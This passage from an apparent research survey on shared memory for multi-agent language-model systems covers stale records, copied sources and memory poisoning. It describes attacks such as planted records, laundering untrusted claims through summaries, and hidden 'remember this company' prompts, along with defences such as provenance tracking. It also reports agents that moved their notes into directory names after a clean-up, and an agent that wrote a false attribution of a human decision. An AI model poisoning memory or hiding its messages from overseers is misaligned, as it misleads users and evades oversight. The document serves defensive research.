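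These models are old, and newer ones may well do better. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that modern reasoning models come close to the exact answer on a different task, updating probabilities from evidence in the prompt. But good reasoning doesn't guarantee good revision. In *DeltaLogic*, the small model Qwen3-1.7B got 66.7% of its first conclusions right but 46.7% after a premise changed, though the test had only 30 problems.

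A good score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can manage stored memory, because the logic problem presents the new sentence as new, whereas an agent has to find it among thousands of records and work out that it is newer. A bad score is more informative. A model that drops unrelated beliefs when it revises a short list of premises is a poor choice for rewriting a shared summary, where Zhang and colleagues saw the same kind of damage accumulate.

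### Deciding at writing or at reading

A store can settle a conflict when the new record arrives, or keep both records and let each reader judge. On explicit updates, *TEPA* (2026) reports 89.0% for a store that replaced old values and 58.3% for one that only added new ones. Settling the conflict in advance brought all four of Hu and Ramachandran's models, even the smallest, close to a perfect score.

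It can also work for implied contradictions. CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues built, checks each new session against older records, including those in related areas, and marks them as active, stale, replaced or unknown. This raised GPT-4o mini's score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was smallest on open requests, where CUPMem still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system. Even when an old address is marked as stale, a model may still fail to plan around the new one.

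A wrong decision made when writing to memory may be permanent. Murshed rebuilt a published method called ERASE, in which a model keeps, rewrites or deletes each of the five stored facts closest to a new statement. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, a reader answered 98.0% of questions correctly. With Qwen2.5-14B, the reader answered 86.7% correctly, and the search results contained no version of 13.3% of the facts. Qwen had deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention.

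Marking records is safer than deleting them, but only if readers see the marks. In the same tests, Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as ended, but its default search did not use those marks. The search put the current value first for 34.7% of questions, and for 83.3% when Murshed made it use the marks.

If agents decide whether a record is out of date only when they read it, no record is lost and they can use evidence that arrived later. But every reader has to repeat the work. When Qin and Lu removed outdated messages at reading time, a model compared every pair of similar messages with different dates, and it would have to do so again for the next question. Two agents sharing a store can also reach different answers from the same records, so one could send a parcel to Oslo and another could send the next one to Lyon. In Wang's tests, verdicts changed from one run to the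 next. The order of the records can also change the result. When Murshed reversed the order in which Qwen2.5-14B saw the records, the effect of sorting search results by date changed from a loss of 22.9 points to a gain of 13.9.

It seems best to decide whether a record is out of date when new information is written, mark the old record instead of deleting it, and let any reader with better evidence reopen the question. A record can also be marked as uncertain. If a customer with an Oslo address mentions a job in Lyon, the store should mark the address as needing confirmation, and the next agent with a parcel to send should ask the customer whether it is still correct.

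## Does agreement among agents count as evidence?

Records that agree are not separate evidence if they come from the same source. On Thursday, r1, r3 and r5 all give a refund window of 30 days and only r4 gives 14. But the three records trace back to one web page, so the shop has one piece of evidence for 30 days, and would still have one if five more agents copied the figure into their own records. An agent that checked an uncertain record by counting how many others agreed with it would favour the wrong refund window.

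If five agents each open the page themselves and agree about its contents, it is very unlikely that any of them misread it. Their agreement is good evidence of what the page contains, but it is not evidence that the page is right, because all five will be wrong if the page is out of date.

The earlier Bayesian weights, a factor of 1.5 for each record of "30 days" and 9 for the signed policy, show how large the mistake can be.

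| Records copied from the page | Probability of 30 days, if an agent counts each record | Probability of 30 days, if it counts the page once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 46% | 14% |
| 10 | 87% | 14% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 14% |

Sources with a shared origin can still add some information of their own. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes Wu's proposal to discount such sources partially, giving each source in a block of *m* a weight of 1/[1 + ρ(*m* − 1)]. The hard part is choosing ρ, which runs from 0 for independent sources to 1 for pure copies. With ρ = 0.5, five agents count as about 1.7 sources, and no number of agents can count as more than two.

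*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) has a stricter test. Two records are independent only if a program can trace each of them to at least one acceptable original source and they share no such source. By this test, r4 is independent of r1, but r5 isn't. A record of unknown origin doesn't count as independent of any other record, which seems the right default.

### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

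That test requires a store that has recorded the source of each record. Websites often copy from each other without attribution, so database researchers had to infer copying from the data. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, did this by looking for shared mistakes. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two careful sources will often agree on the truth but are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

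Let ε be the probability that a source gets a value wrong, *n* the number of possible false values, and *c* the probability that a copier copies any given value. Two independent sources give the same false value with probability ε²/*n*. If one copies from the other, the probability is *c*ε + (1 − *c*)ε²/*n*. With ε = 0.2, *n* = 10 and *c* = 0.8, these probabilities are 0.4% and 16.1%, so each shared mistake multiplies the odds that one source copied the other by about 40. Each shared true value multiplies those odds by only 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

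In the paper's example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The third source has three employers wrong, and the fourth and fifth copy from it, so a majority vote gets the same three wrong. The algorithm starts with no information about which values are true, so it estimates which sources copied, uses this to estimate the true values, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. The first two sources share three values, and the algorithm initially estimates an 87% probability of copying between them. It lowers this to 18% once it classifies all three values as true. It gets four of the five employers right, and all five when it also estimates each source's accuracy.

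A suspected copier still gets part of a vote, since it may have checked some values itself. Suppose three sources agree, *c* is 0.8, and each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent. The first source counts as 1 vote, the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the third as 0.68² = 0.46, for a total of 2.14 votes.

This method works less well for agent memory. Two agents may have written about only one of the same topics, which leaves almost nothing to compare. Two sources that were both right last year can also share an outdated value without copying. Dong and colleagues extend their model to allow for some false values being more common than others. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that sources can be related in ways other than copying. For example, agents that run on the same model may misread a document in the same way. A shared store has one advantage over the web, which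 is that it can record who copied what.

### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

Li and colleagues included Dong's method in their Correlated Promotion Benchmark, a test of memory shared by six agents. In each scenario, the agents received invented documents over six rounds and proposed claims for the store, and a policy decided which to admit. The researchers had written the documents, so they knew which were false and which were copies. They tested each of four models (three small open ones and Claude Opus 5) on 100 scenarios under each of eight policies.

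Two policies served as limits, since one admitted every claim and the other admitted none. The majority vote admitted a claim if a cited source supported it and nothing in view contradicted it. Another policy had a language model judge each claim. The source-type gate admitted a claim if it had fresh support from an authoritative type of document, such as an official register, and nothing contradicted it. The other three discounted copies. One merged near-duplicates and then required two sources, one was Dong's method, and one sent every claim whose sources were related to review.

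The table gives the range across the four models. The last two columns show how often a reader with access only to the store gave the false value and how often it gave the true value in scenarios that had one.

| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Reader gave false value | Reader gave true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
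| Model as judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Source-type gate | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |
| Copy discounting, three rules | 12–33% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 13–17% |

The source-type gate did best by a wide margin. Under the other policies that still let the reader answer, the reader gave the false value in 22 to 47% of scenarios, except when Claude Opus 5 was the judge. With that judge, the reader gave the false value in 19% of scenarios and the true value in only 40%. Discounting copies kept out many falsehoods but even more of the truth, so the reader usually had no basis for an answer. Some of the gate's success comes from how the researchers wrote the scenarios. With the gate, the reader found the true value 90% of the time in two types of scenario that supplied an authoritative document, and never in a third type that didn't.

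The reader repeated an uncontested false record in 97 to 99% of probes. When a true record was stored beside the false one, the reader gave only the false value in 15% of 160 probes and both values in another 29%. The models also differed much more in these probes. The false value appeared in 60% of Qwen's answers but only 16% of Claude Opus 5's, so a stronger model does help when it has both records to compare. A true record may protect less as false records accumulate, since the reader gave only the false value in 42% of the 24 probes with three or more false records beside a true one. All of these probes came from one type of scenario, in which an official confirmation arrived two rounds after the conflict.

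### Reworded copies and false labels

In some scenarios, one agent received two documents with the same false claim, the second copied from the first. The table shows how often the reader then gave the false value. The last two rows are diagnostic tests, which Li and colleagues ran only on Qwen and Claude Opus 5.

| Policy | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled authoritative |
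|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Model as judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Source-type gate | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Copy discounting, three rules | 0% | 65–72% | 72–75% |
| Copy discounting by meaning | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Copy discounting with the true origins | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three copy-discounting rules compared wording, so a reworded copy got past them. Comparing meaning worked much better. The gate did not detect copying, and when the researchers labelled the reworded copy as a register document, false answers rose from 0 to 70%. The gate's safety therefore depends on how reliably the labels are assigned.

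Two published systems, Mem0 and A-MemGuard, did little to keep falsehoods out. With Mem0 as the store and no other filter, false beliefs were present at the end of 50 to 62% of scenarios, almost the same as with the plain store. Mem0 merged 5 to 86% of the admitted claims into existing memories, depending on the model, but much of this merging only combined new false claims with old ones. A-MemGuard, a defence against memory poisoning, checks whether a claim is consistent with its cited sources and with similar records. It rejected only 18% of the false claims with Llama and at most 1% with the other models, because the false claims came with supporting documents. With Claude Opus 5, it held back about half of all claims, none of them false.

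### What perfect knowledge of copying would add

The rule in the last row of the table accepts any claim with two independent sources, and it is given the true origin of every document, which no real policy would have. It blocked every copy. But when a false claim had a second, independent source, the rule admitted it in 19 of 20 scenarios, compared with 18 of 20 for true claims. It also rejected every true claim whose only other source was a copy. The same rule would keep r4 out of the shop's store, since there is only one signed policy.

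Li and colleagues also tested the policy that admits everything with agents that could not read the store. With Claude Opus 5, claims per scenario fell from 8.3 to 2.2, so about three quarters of them had depended on reading the store. But the number of false records written over 60 scenarios barely changed, from 28 to 27, and with Qwen it stayed at 33. The false claims had come from the documents, and the agents' repetition only made them look better supported. For a store that admits everything, checking incoming documents therefore seems more useful than keeping agents from reading each other's records.

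Li and colleagues' results do not show that repetition is harmless. Extra agreement could not affect a policy that already admitted every claim, and they did not test whether it leads a vote-counting policy to admit more falsehoods. In a store that counts votes, agents could create the circular support that Doyle's system bans.

Better rules are probably possible. On a separate set of 400 fixed cases, a simple statistical model trained on labelled examples chose the right action 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best hand-written rule. But the model needed all the evidence about a case at once, which a live store rarely has.

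### Sending repeated claims to a person

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) proposes GovMem, a system that decides whether a lesson from agents' logs should become lasting memory. It groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event, looks for counterevidence, and then promotes the lesson, rejects it or sends it to a person for review. On artificial data, 59.7% of the records promoted for being repeated were bad. GovMem reduced this to 4.0% and sent 15% of candidates to review.

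Qi and colleagues also tested it on 120 candidates from their own project's logs and reports, which people had labelled.

| Method | Unsafe records among those promoted | Good records promoted automatically | Candidates sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote anything repeated | 44% | 100% | 0% |
| Check source and scope | 37% | 99% | 4% |
| GovMem | 3% | 45% | 69% |
| Review everything without independent support | 3% | 88% | 49% |
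| GPT-5.5 as judge | 10% | 97% | 38% |

GovMem was very safe but left most of the work to people. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler rule in the fourth row was just as safe and needed less review. When Li and colleagues tested a version of that rule, it rejected most true claims. One likely reason is that the candidates in the GovMem test came with labels showing how their evidence was related, while Li's version inferred this from the wording. Also, nobody in Li's test reviewed the claims that the rule held back.

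A harder test used 133 candidates from the logs of other coding agents. Reviewers found none safe to promote automatically. They rejected all 11 that had passed an automatic verification check, which had accepted things like routine test output as proof. But Qi and colleagues had deliberately chosen doubtful and high-impact candidates, so the result doesn't mean such logs contain nothing worth saving.

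### Counting sources when an agent reads

Even after copies enter a memory store, a system can discount them when it answers a question. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CAMA that retrieves ten records for each question. A trained network uses the question, the records' text and any recorded provenance to sort them into up to six groups, each meant to represent one underlying piece of evidence. CAMA then averages the support within each group, so extra copies add no weight.

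The effective number of sources is 1/Σ*p*ⱼ², where *p*ⱼ is group *j*'s share of the evidence. In the shop, r1, r3 and r5 would form one group and r4 another. Each group has a share of one half, so the four records count as 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2 sources. When this number is too low, CAMA can search again or trace a record back to its parent, up to three times in all. The extra search matters because copies also crowd other evidence out of the results. In an example from *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026), a user asks for low-carb frozen vegetables, but rewritten copies of an old recommendation for keto bars, which may have been right when the agent made it, crowd out the correction.

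Lin and colleagues tested CAMA on three memory benchmarks after adding paraphrases and summaries of the same evidence. On one benchmark, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, CAMA found the correct answer in 71.2% of cases where copies outnumbered the evidence for that answer. Majority voting found it in 33.5%, and the best rival method, in which several agents debate the evidence, in 60.7%. CAMA's figure fell to 48.2% without the grouping and to 63.4% without provenance, so the grouping contributed more than provenance.

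These are strong results, but the researchers generated the copies themselves and kept their provenance intact, which makes the copies easier to group than those in a real store. CAMA also used 14,600 tokens per question, compared with 3,200 for a plain search. CAMA leaves the false records in place, so the next reader has to sort them again.

### When the group talks an agent out of the truth

In the shop, an agent can learn the refund window only from documents and records. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, studied the opposite case, in which a model already knows the answer. They asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after other agents had argued for a wrong answer. In one version the agents had roles, such as an expert who endorses the claim or a doubter who later agrees. GPT-5's error rate rose from 17.6% to 41.6%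 in this version, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 20.5% to 45.9%. All 13 models made more mistakes under this pressure, though none is among the strongest of December 2026.

The researchers also tested models that were later given only a summary of a discussion's conclusions. After a discussion without roles, GPT-5 gave up 27.4% of its correct answers immediately but only 3.0% when it later worked from the summary. Claude 3.5 Haiku barely improved (53.3% and 49.4%), and Llama 3.1-8B got worse (61.7% and 85.1%). A summary can therefore preserve a group's mistake after the discussion ends, at least with weaker models.

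Without roles, the agents' influence levelled off at about seven agents. With roles, it peaked at six, and the tested models made fewer errors when facing groups of nine or more than when answering alone. Xu and colleagues suspect the models distrusted so much coordinated agreement.

GPT-4o gave up 17.8% of its correct answers, down from 46.0%, when it was told to start from its own knowledge and justify any change of mind. This instruction wouldn't help with a refund window, which no model knows in advance. Training a model to resist the group can also go too far. After training only on examples of resistance, Llama 3.1-8B abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers even when the rest of the group was right. Adding examples in which the group was helpful reduced this to 1.1% and kept most of the resistance to false claims.

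Having a judge review the agents' conclusions may not be enough either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the final decision came from a majority vote or from a judge that could read the original material. Outside checks look more promising. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured how much false claims grew as six agents exchanged messages. A defence that combined outside verification with adjustable trust in each agent, and isolated unreliable ones, cut the growth factor from 1.34 to 1.08.

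### When votes should count

Voting can still improve accuracy when the sources' errors are independent. If five agents each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth's answer, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

Dong and colleagues prove more generally that the value with the most votes is the most likely to be true if sources are independent and equally accurate, and each is more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. With ten equally likely false values, an accuracy of just over 9% is enough, because the errors are split among the ten. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, extend the idea to sources of unequal accuracy by giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

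GovMem's data fit this, though three of the four groups described here are tiny. Among 83 candidates that Qi and colleagues sorted by type of support, 15% of the 46 with independent support were unsafe to promote. All three that rested on a copied source were unsafe, as were all four whose agents had shared a prompt and half of the eight whose agents had shared a tool. A good test of any voting system would directly compare repeated support with independent support, as *GraphEcho* (2026) does by presenting one source in several forms and, separately, five sources with distinct origins. Only the five distinct sources should make a system more confident.

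For the shop, voting makes most sense when no document settles the question, such as how long parcels to Lyon usually take. Five agents that each tracked a different parcel have five observations, and the shop should take their agreement seriously. The company sets the refund window, so one careful reading of the signed policy is better evidence than any number of records copied from the web page.

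## Does provenance survive summarising, copying and attack?

One reading of the signed policy can outweigh twenty copies of a web page only if the memory store still shows which document each record came from. Summarising and copying often erase this information, and attackers can exploit the loss to make a false claim look like the shop's own knowledge.

### How a planted record outlives the session

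Attackers can hide instructions or false statements in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. This normally affects only the current session. Memory poisoning lasts longer because the agent saves the false statement, and a search can return it weeks later to a different agent without further action by the attacker.

Rules that favour the newest, most repeated or most confidently worded record help an attacker, who can easily give a record any of these traits. Capping trust in a record according to the channel it came through, as Nous does, limits this advantage only while the record stays linked to that channel.

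Researchers have gradually shown that an attacker needs very little access. AgentPoison (2024) assumed the attacker could write directly to the store. In MINJA (2025), an ordinary user's questions lead the agent to write the false record itself. MemoryGraft (2025) plants false accounts of successful past tasks, which agents then imitate. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) collects some of their results. AgentPoison succeeded 62% of the time with one planted record among 23,000. MINJA got its records into memory in about 98% of attempts, and ten MemoryGraft records in a store of 110 made up 48% of what searches returned.

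### Why some agents are easier to poison

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker could only place text in material the agent read during a task. The table shows how often the agent saved the attacker's message and how often a saved message then influenced a later session.

| Form of the message | OpenClaw, saved | OpenClaw, later influence | Hermes, saved | Hermes, later influence |
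|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Request triggered by the user's reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeated claim | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False account of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| False step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

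Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves information more readily, condenses its memory sooner and loads that memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks in memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Both used the same model, so the difference must come from their design, though the test doesn't separate the effects of these three features. Repetition worked especially well on Hermes because the model treats repeated statements as important when it condenses its history.

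The features that make Hermes easier to poison also help an agent with long tasks, so removing them could make it worse at those tasks. Dash and colleagues tested only one model, and they put emails and web pages directly into the prompt, labelled as untrusted. Real attacks could therefore succeed more or less often than in their tests. The study also excluded memory stores shared by several users, where one saved message could reach many more agents.

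A store that already holds good records is harder to poison. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used the MINJA attack to try to make a medical-records agent, whose memory all staff share, return another patient's data.

| Store and search | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty at the start, search returns 3 records | 62% | 53% |
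| 6 legitimate records at the start, search returns 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 legitimate records at the start, search returns 10 | 38% | 27% |

With GPT-4o mini, the legitimate records mostly kept the false ones out of the search results. Llama still accepted nearly all the false records but followed the correct examples beside them. The protection weakened when the search returned more records, because the results then included more false ones.

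This is encouraging for a busy store, but the test used only one pair of patients. The search compared records character by character, which favoured legitimate records that named only the right patient. An attacker can also choose a subject the store has no records on yet.

### Records that look harmless when an agent writes them

Checking the wording of new records has clear limits. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors built to catch hidden instructions. The best caught 84% of the messages that contained recognisable commands or triggers but only 43% of those that read like ordinary information.

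Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used a model to score each candidate record for trustworthiness. With GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records, all with a perfect score, and 54 of them were planted.

Some records are harmful only when combined with others, or only when a particular kind of request arrives. In the shop, one record might name a second payment service and another might give its address. Each looks routine, but together they cause harm when an agent uses them to pay a refund. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,227 such cases on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how often the planted records produced the answer the attacker wanted.

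| Defence | One harmful record | Harmful only in combination | Harmful only later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Model judges each record at writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Search favours reliable sources | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check removed 89% of the successful attacks that used one harmful record, but only 56% of those that combined records and 64% of those that took effect later. It examines each record separately, before anyone knows what later agents will ask. Gao and colleagues fairly call this a structural blind spot, but a filter that stops more than half of these attacks is still worth having. Favouring reliable sources helped most against attacks that combined records, probably because such an attack fails if the search misses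 one of them.

Planted records also did more damage when they arrived through tools or other agents than through users. When the researchers removed the planted records from the search results, 89 to 96% of the corrupted answers became correct. Removing planted records therefore works well if somebody can identify them, which is much easier when their provenance has survived.

### How a false claim loses its origin

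Laundering occurs when an agent rewrites, summarises or copies a record and loses the information that it came from an untrusted source. Suppose a reseller's web page falsely gives the shop's refund window as 60 days.

| Step | What an agent writes | Writer on file | True origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A reseller's page gives a refund window of 60 days" | Support agent, citing the page | Web page |
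| 2 | "Refund window: 60 days", in the evening summary | Summarising agent | Web page |
| 3 | "Apply our 60-day refund window", in the team's notes | Support agent | Web page |

Nobody has forged anything and each agent has done normal work, but a memory store that ranks records by their latest writer now gives the claim the same rank as the shop's own notes. MemTX failed in a similar way when an agent copied text without declaring its source.

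*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two other attacks. A trusted tool can return text that an attacker supplied, so the claim seems to come from the tool. An attacker can also plant several records that appear to confirm one another.

Signing records doesn't prevent laundering. A signature proves who wrote a record and that nobody has changed it since, so the team's note in step 3 would have a valid one. In Sharma's tests, attackers who wrote to the store without the secret key succeeded at least 93% of the time, and requiring signatures cut that to zero. But an attacker who is also a legitimate user can still get signed records into the store through the agent.

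For that case, SMSR retrieves 20 records, draws five random samples of five records each, answers the question once from each sample, and takes the majority answer. One planted record then succeeded in 8.0% of trials, below the proved limit of 10.4%. By the same formula, the limit rises to 40% with two planted records and 68% with three, so this method gives little assurance against an attacker who plants the same claim more than once.

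Sharma also argues that no fixed filter based on content alone can guarantee protection, because an attacker can always write a fluent falsehood that passes it. The proof is loose, since a filter that rejects everything is an exception. Still, the practical conclusion seems right, and a store should record where information came from when an agent first writes it down.

### Carrying the label through each rewrite

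Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, sign each record and link it to its parents, the records that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the result. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted records to 3 for outside material, and a new record *c* takes the worst level among its influential parents:

trust(*c*) = max {trust(*p*) : *p* is a parent of *c* and *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ}

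where τ is a threshold. The reseller's page has level 3, so the summary and the team's note also get level 3. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, a program blocks any action whose justification comes from a record at level 2 or 3. Agents can still use the record to answer questions, so one could tell a customer that the window is 60 days but couldn't pay a refund because of it.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites if every link along the way has a weight above τ. The proof is short because each such link passes the label to the next record. The difficulty is making sure the links exist and have high enough weights.

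In the simplest setting, every record in the context gets a weight of 1, so the label survives as long as the system logs the context. A more selective setting uses a language model to estimate the weights. In one scripted example, the weight was 0.9 for the first rewrite and fell by 30% with each further one, reaching 0.31 at the fourth and 0.22 at the fifth. With τ = 0.3, the label disappears at the fifth rewrite. The claim then counts as trusted, because MemLineage by default treats any record without an influential parent as trusted.

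A record with no declared parents gets the same benefit. Operators can choose a strict mode that blocks sensitive actions based on such records, but the mode also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had saved directly.

In a scripted test without a language model, signatures alone stopped one of three attacks, while MemLineage stopped all three and allowed all four harmless tasks. Ouyang and Hou also tested GPT-5.3-Codex over two sessions. The agent summarised an outside document in the first session and recalled the summary in the second. Without a defence, it took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials, and with MemLineage it never did.

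Legitimate tasks often mix trusted and untrusted information. A rule that blocked all sensitive actions whenever the context contained anything untrusted allowed none of 13 such tasks. Checking the origin of each value separately, such as a payment's recipient and amount, allowed nine of the tasks and blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

### Binding authority to the origin

In Louck's system, TMA-NM, a monitor outside the model assigns each record's origin based on the channel it came through, never on its text. External material can't authorise an action, and anything an agent or tool derives from it inherits that limit. An action based on such material goes ahead only if two independent trusted sources support the value or the user approves that exact action.

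Louck used a program called a model checker to explore every state of a small version of the system, with three records, up to two sessions and 3,270 reachable states. No outside record caused an action without the required support in any of these states. The checker found such actions when the system wrote records without their origin, and when it based decisions on content or on links that an attacker could alter. A further argument, checked partly by the program and partly by hand, extends the first result to larger stores.

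The proof assumes that the monitor labels every channel correctly and that paraphrasing a record changes its text and links but not its origin label. A real summary is a new record, so the monitor has to identify which material the agent used and copy that material's label to the summary. MemLineage's simplest setting collects much the same information, so the two designs are more alike than they first appear.

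Louck tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The last two columns of the table show how often legitimate actions went ahead without the user having to approve them.

| What the defence relies on | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate, with two trusted sources | Legitimate, with outside information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
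| Trust score for content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Links between records | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The third row is a stand-in for MemLineage that can lose the link when an agent summarises. Ouyang and Hou's simplest setting would normally keep that link, so the 47% describes a weaker configuration than theirs. TMA-NM blocks every action that rests on outside information alone until the user approves it. The shop has only one signed policy, so a refund based on the web page would need approval even if the policy agreed with the page.

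TMA-NM keeps origins in a separate log that can only grow, so a memory product can merge or reword text without erasing the record of where it came from. When Louck ran it on top of Mem0, the attack success rate fell from 50% to zero in 96 trials, and the agents completed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions as before. Like MemLineage, TMA-NM doesn't stop an agent from repeating a false statement in an answer. It also doesn't cover memory shared across agents, so it would need more work before the shop could rely on it.

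### Hiding untrusted text until somebody approves it

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and keeps the main agent from reading untrusted memory without approval. A separate model without tools searches that memory and gives the main agent only a reference to what it found. Before the agent can read the text or pass it to a tool, a person or another model must approve it at a gate that displays the exact text, its source and the user's instruction. Summaries of untrusted text remain untrusted.

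Jiang and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or exact text that somebody accepted for that tool.
- If two runs have the same starting point, random choices and user input, and the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions, the agent behaves identically, whatever else the untrusted memory contains.

The proof assistant Lean verified both guarantees for a single user and for runs of any length. The second guarantee covers answers as well as actions, which neither MemLineage nor TMA-NM does. Both guarantees require correct labels, stored text that never changes and a gate that displays that text faithfully. The first also assumes that whoever accepts a value means to authorise it. Neither ensures that the accepted text is true, so a careless employee could still approve the 60-day refund window.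 Approvals also don't expire, so an agent could keep using an approved refund window with the same tool after the company had changed that window.

When language models operated the gate, no attack succeeded in tests with seven main models. But in tests with four of those models, only 0 to 10% of attacks succeeded even when the gate accepted everything, so this is weak evidence that the models judge requests well. Their wrongful rejections are more informative. The main models rejected 3 to 14% of harmless requests when they checked their own requests, and two small Qwen models rejected 5 to 34%.

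PerMIT can also share approvals. Once ten different users or agents have accepted an item for a tool, others can use it with that tool without checking it again. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a false item has at most a 0.9% chance of gaining this community approval if the attacker controls two identities and each honest reviewer catches a false item 60% of the time. That limit applies to each attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying has a better chance overall.

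Reviewers that make the same mistakes also increase the risk. Jiang and colleagues recommend drawing reviewers from different models, but in their live test each community of up to 90 agents used a single model family. None of the 12 planted items gained approval, but 12 items are too few to test such a low limit. In the largest community, shared knowledge raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on telecom support tasks from 0.65 to 0.80. There was no measurable gain in banking, where agents could already look up most of what they needed.

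| System | What the proof guarantees | What it assumes | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemLineage | An untrusted label survives any number of rewrites | A sufficiently strong link at every step | Sensitive actions based on outside material |
| TMA-NM | Outside material can't cause an action without support or approval | Correct origin labels that follow every rewrite | Actions based on outside material, until two trusted sources or the user support them |
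| PerMIT | Outside text reaches a sensitive tool only after approval, and hidden text has no other influence | Correct labels, unchanged records, faithful displays and sound approvals | All outside text, until somebody approves it |

All three can be too cautious in a busy store. If the web page happens to be in the context when an agent reads the signed policy, MemLineage's simplest setting marks r4 as untrusted too. After a few rounds of summarising, most of the store could have that label, and employees would soon approve requests without reading them. Citing a passage for each value, as MemTxn requires, would reduce the problem.

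### Attacks and accidents outside the laboratory

The attacks described so far were demonstrations in which researchers planted the records themselves. Dash and colleagues also mention cases involving two real products, Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, but security researchers carried out those attacks too, to show that they were possible.

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports that some companies used web page buttons offering an AI summary to give the assistant a hidden request as well. The request was to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a repost of Microsoft's findings, reports more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

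This is good evidence that people outside research are trying to poison agent memory. It doesn't show how often an assistant saved the request or changed its advice. Microsoft illustrates the possible harm with a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation, but the supplier is fictitious.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gave "Memory & Context Poisoning" its own entry, ASI06, in the list for AI agents that it released in December 2025. Its 2025 list for language-model applications had covered poisoned retrieval data under a broader entry, LLM08. The new entry gives developers a common name for the risk, but it doesn't measure how many attacks have happened.

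A shared store can also spread unwanted information without an outsider's involvement. *The decision was mine, except I never made it* (Ward, 2026) recounts an incident that OpenAI reported in August 2026. Agents that couldn't carry out an action began leaving notes for other agents in a shared file store. After a clean-up removed the files, the agents put their notes in directory names. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to habits the agents had learned from a legitimate tool for working together.

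Ward also describes a false attribution in a workflow where several agents share documents. One agent's reasoning relied on a decision attributed to "Phil", Ward's first name. Ward had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had apparently written the false attribution into the shared documents. Ward noticed only because the reasoning happened to be on screen, and says similar things have happened a few times.

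Ward argues that this is worse than an ordinary stale record, because agents question a doubtful fact but defer to a human decision. This is plausible, but one person's account can't establish it. In Kwon's tests, most models trusted a false memory whether or not it named an authority, so Ward's agent might have followed the instruction even if it had named no one.

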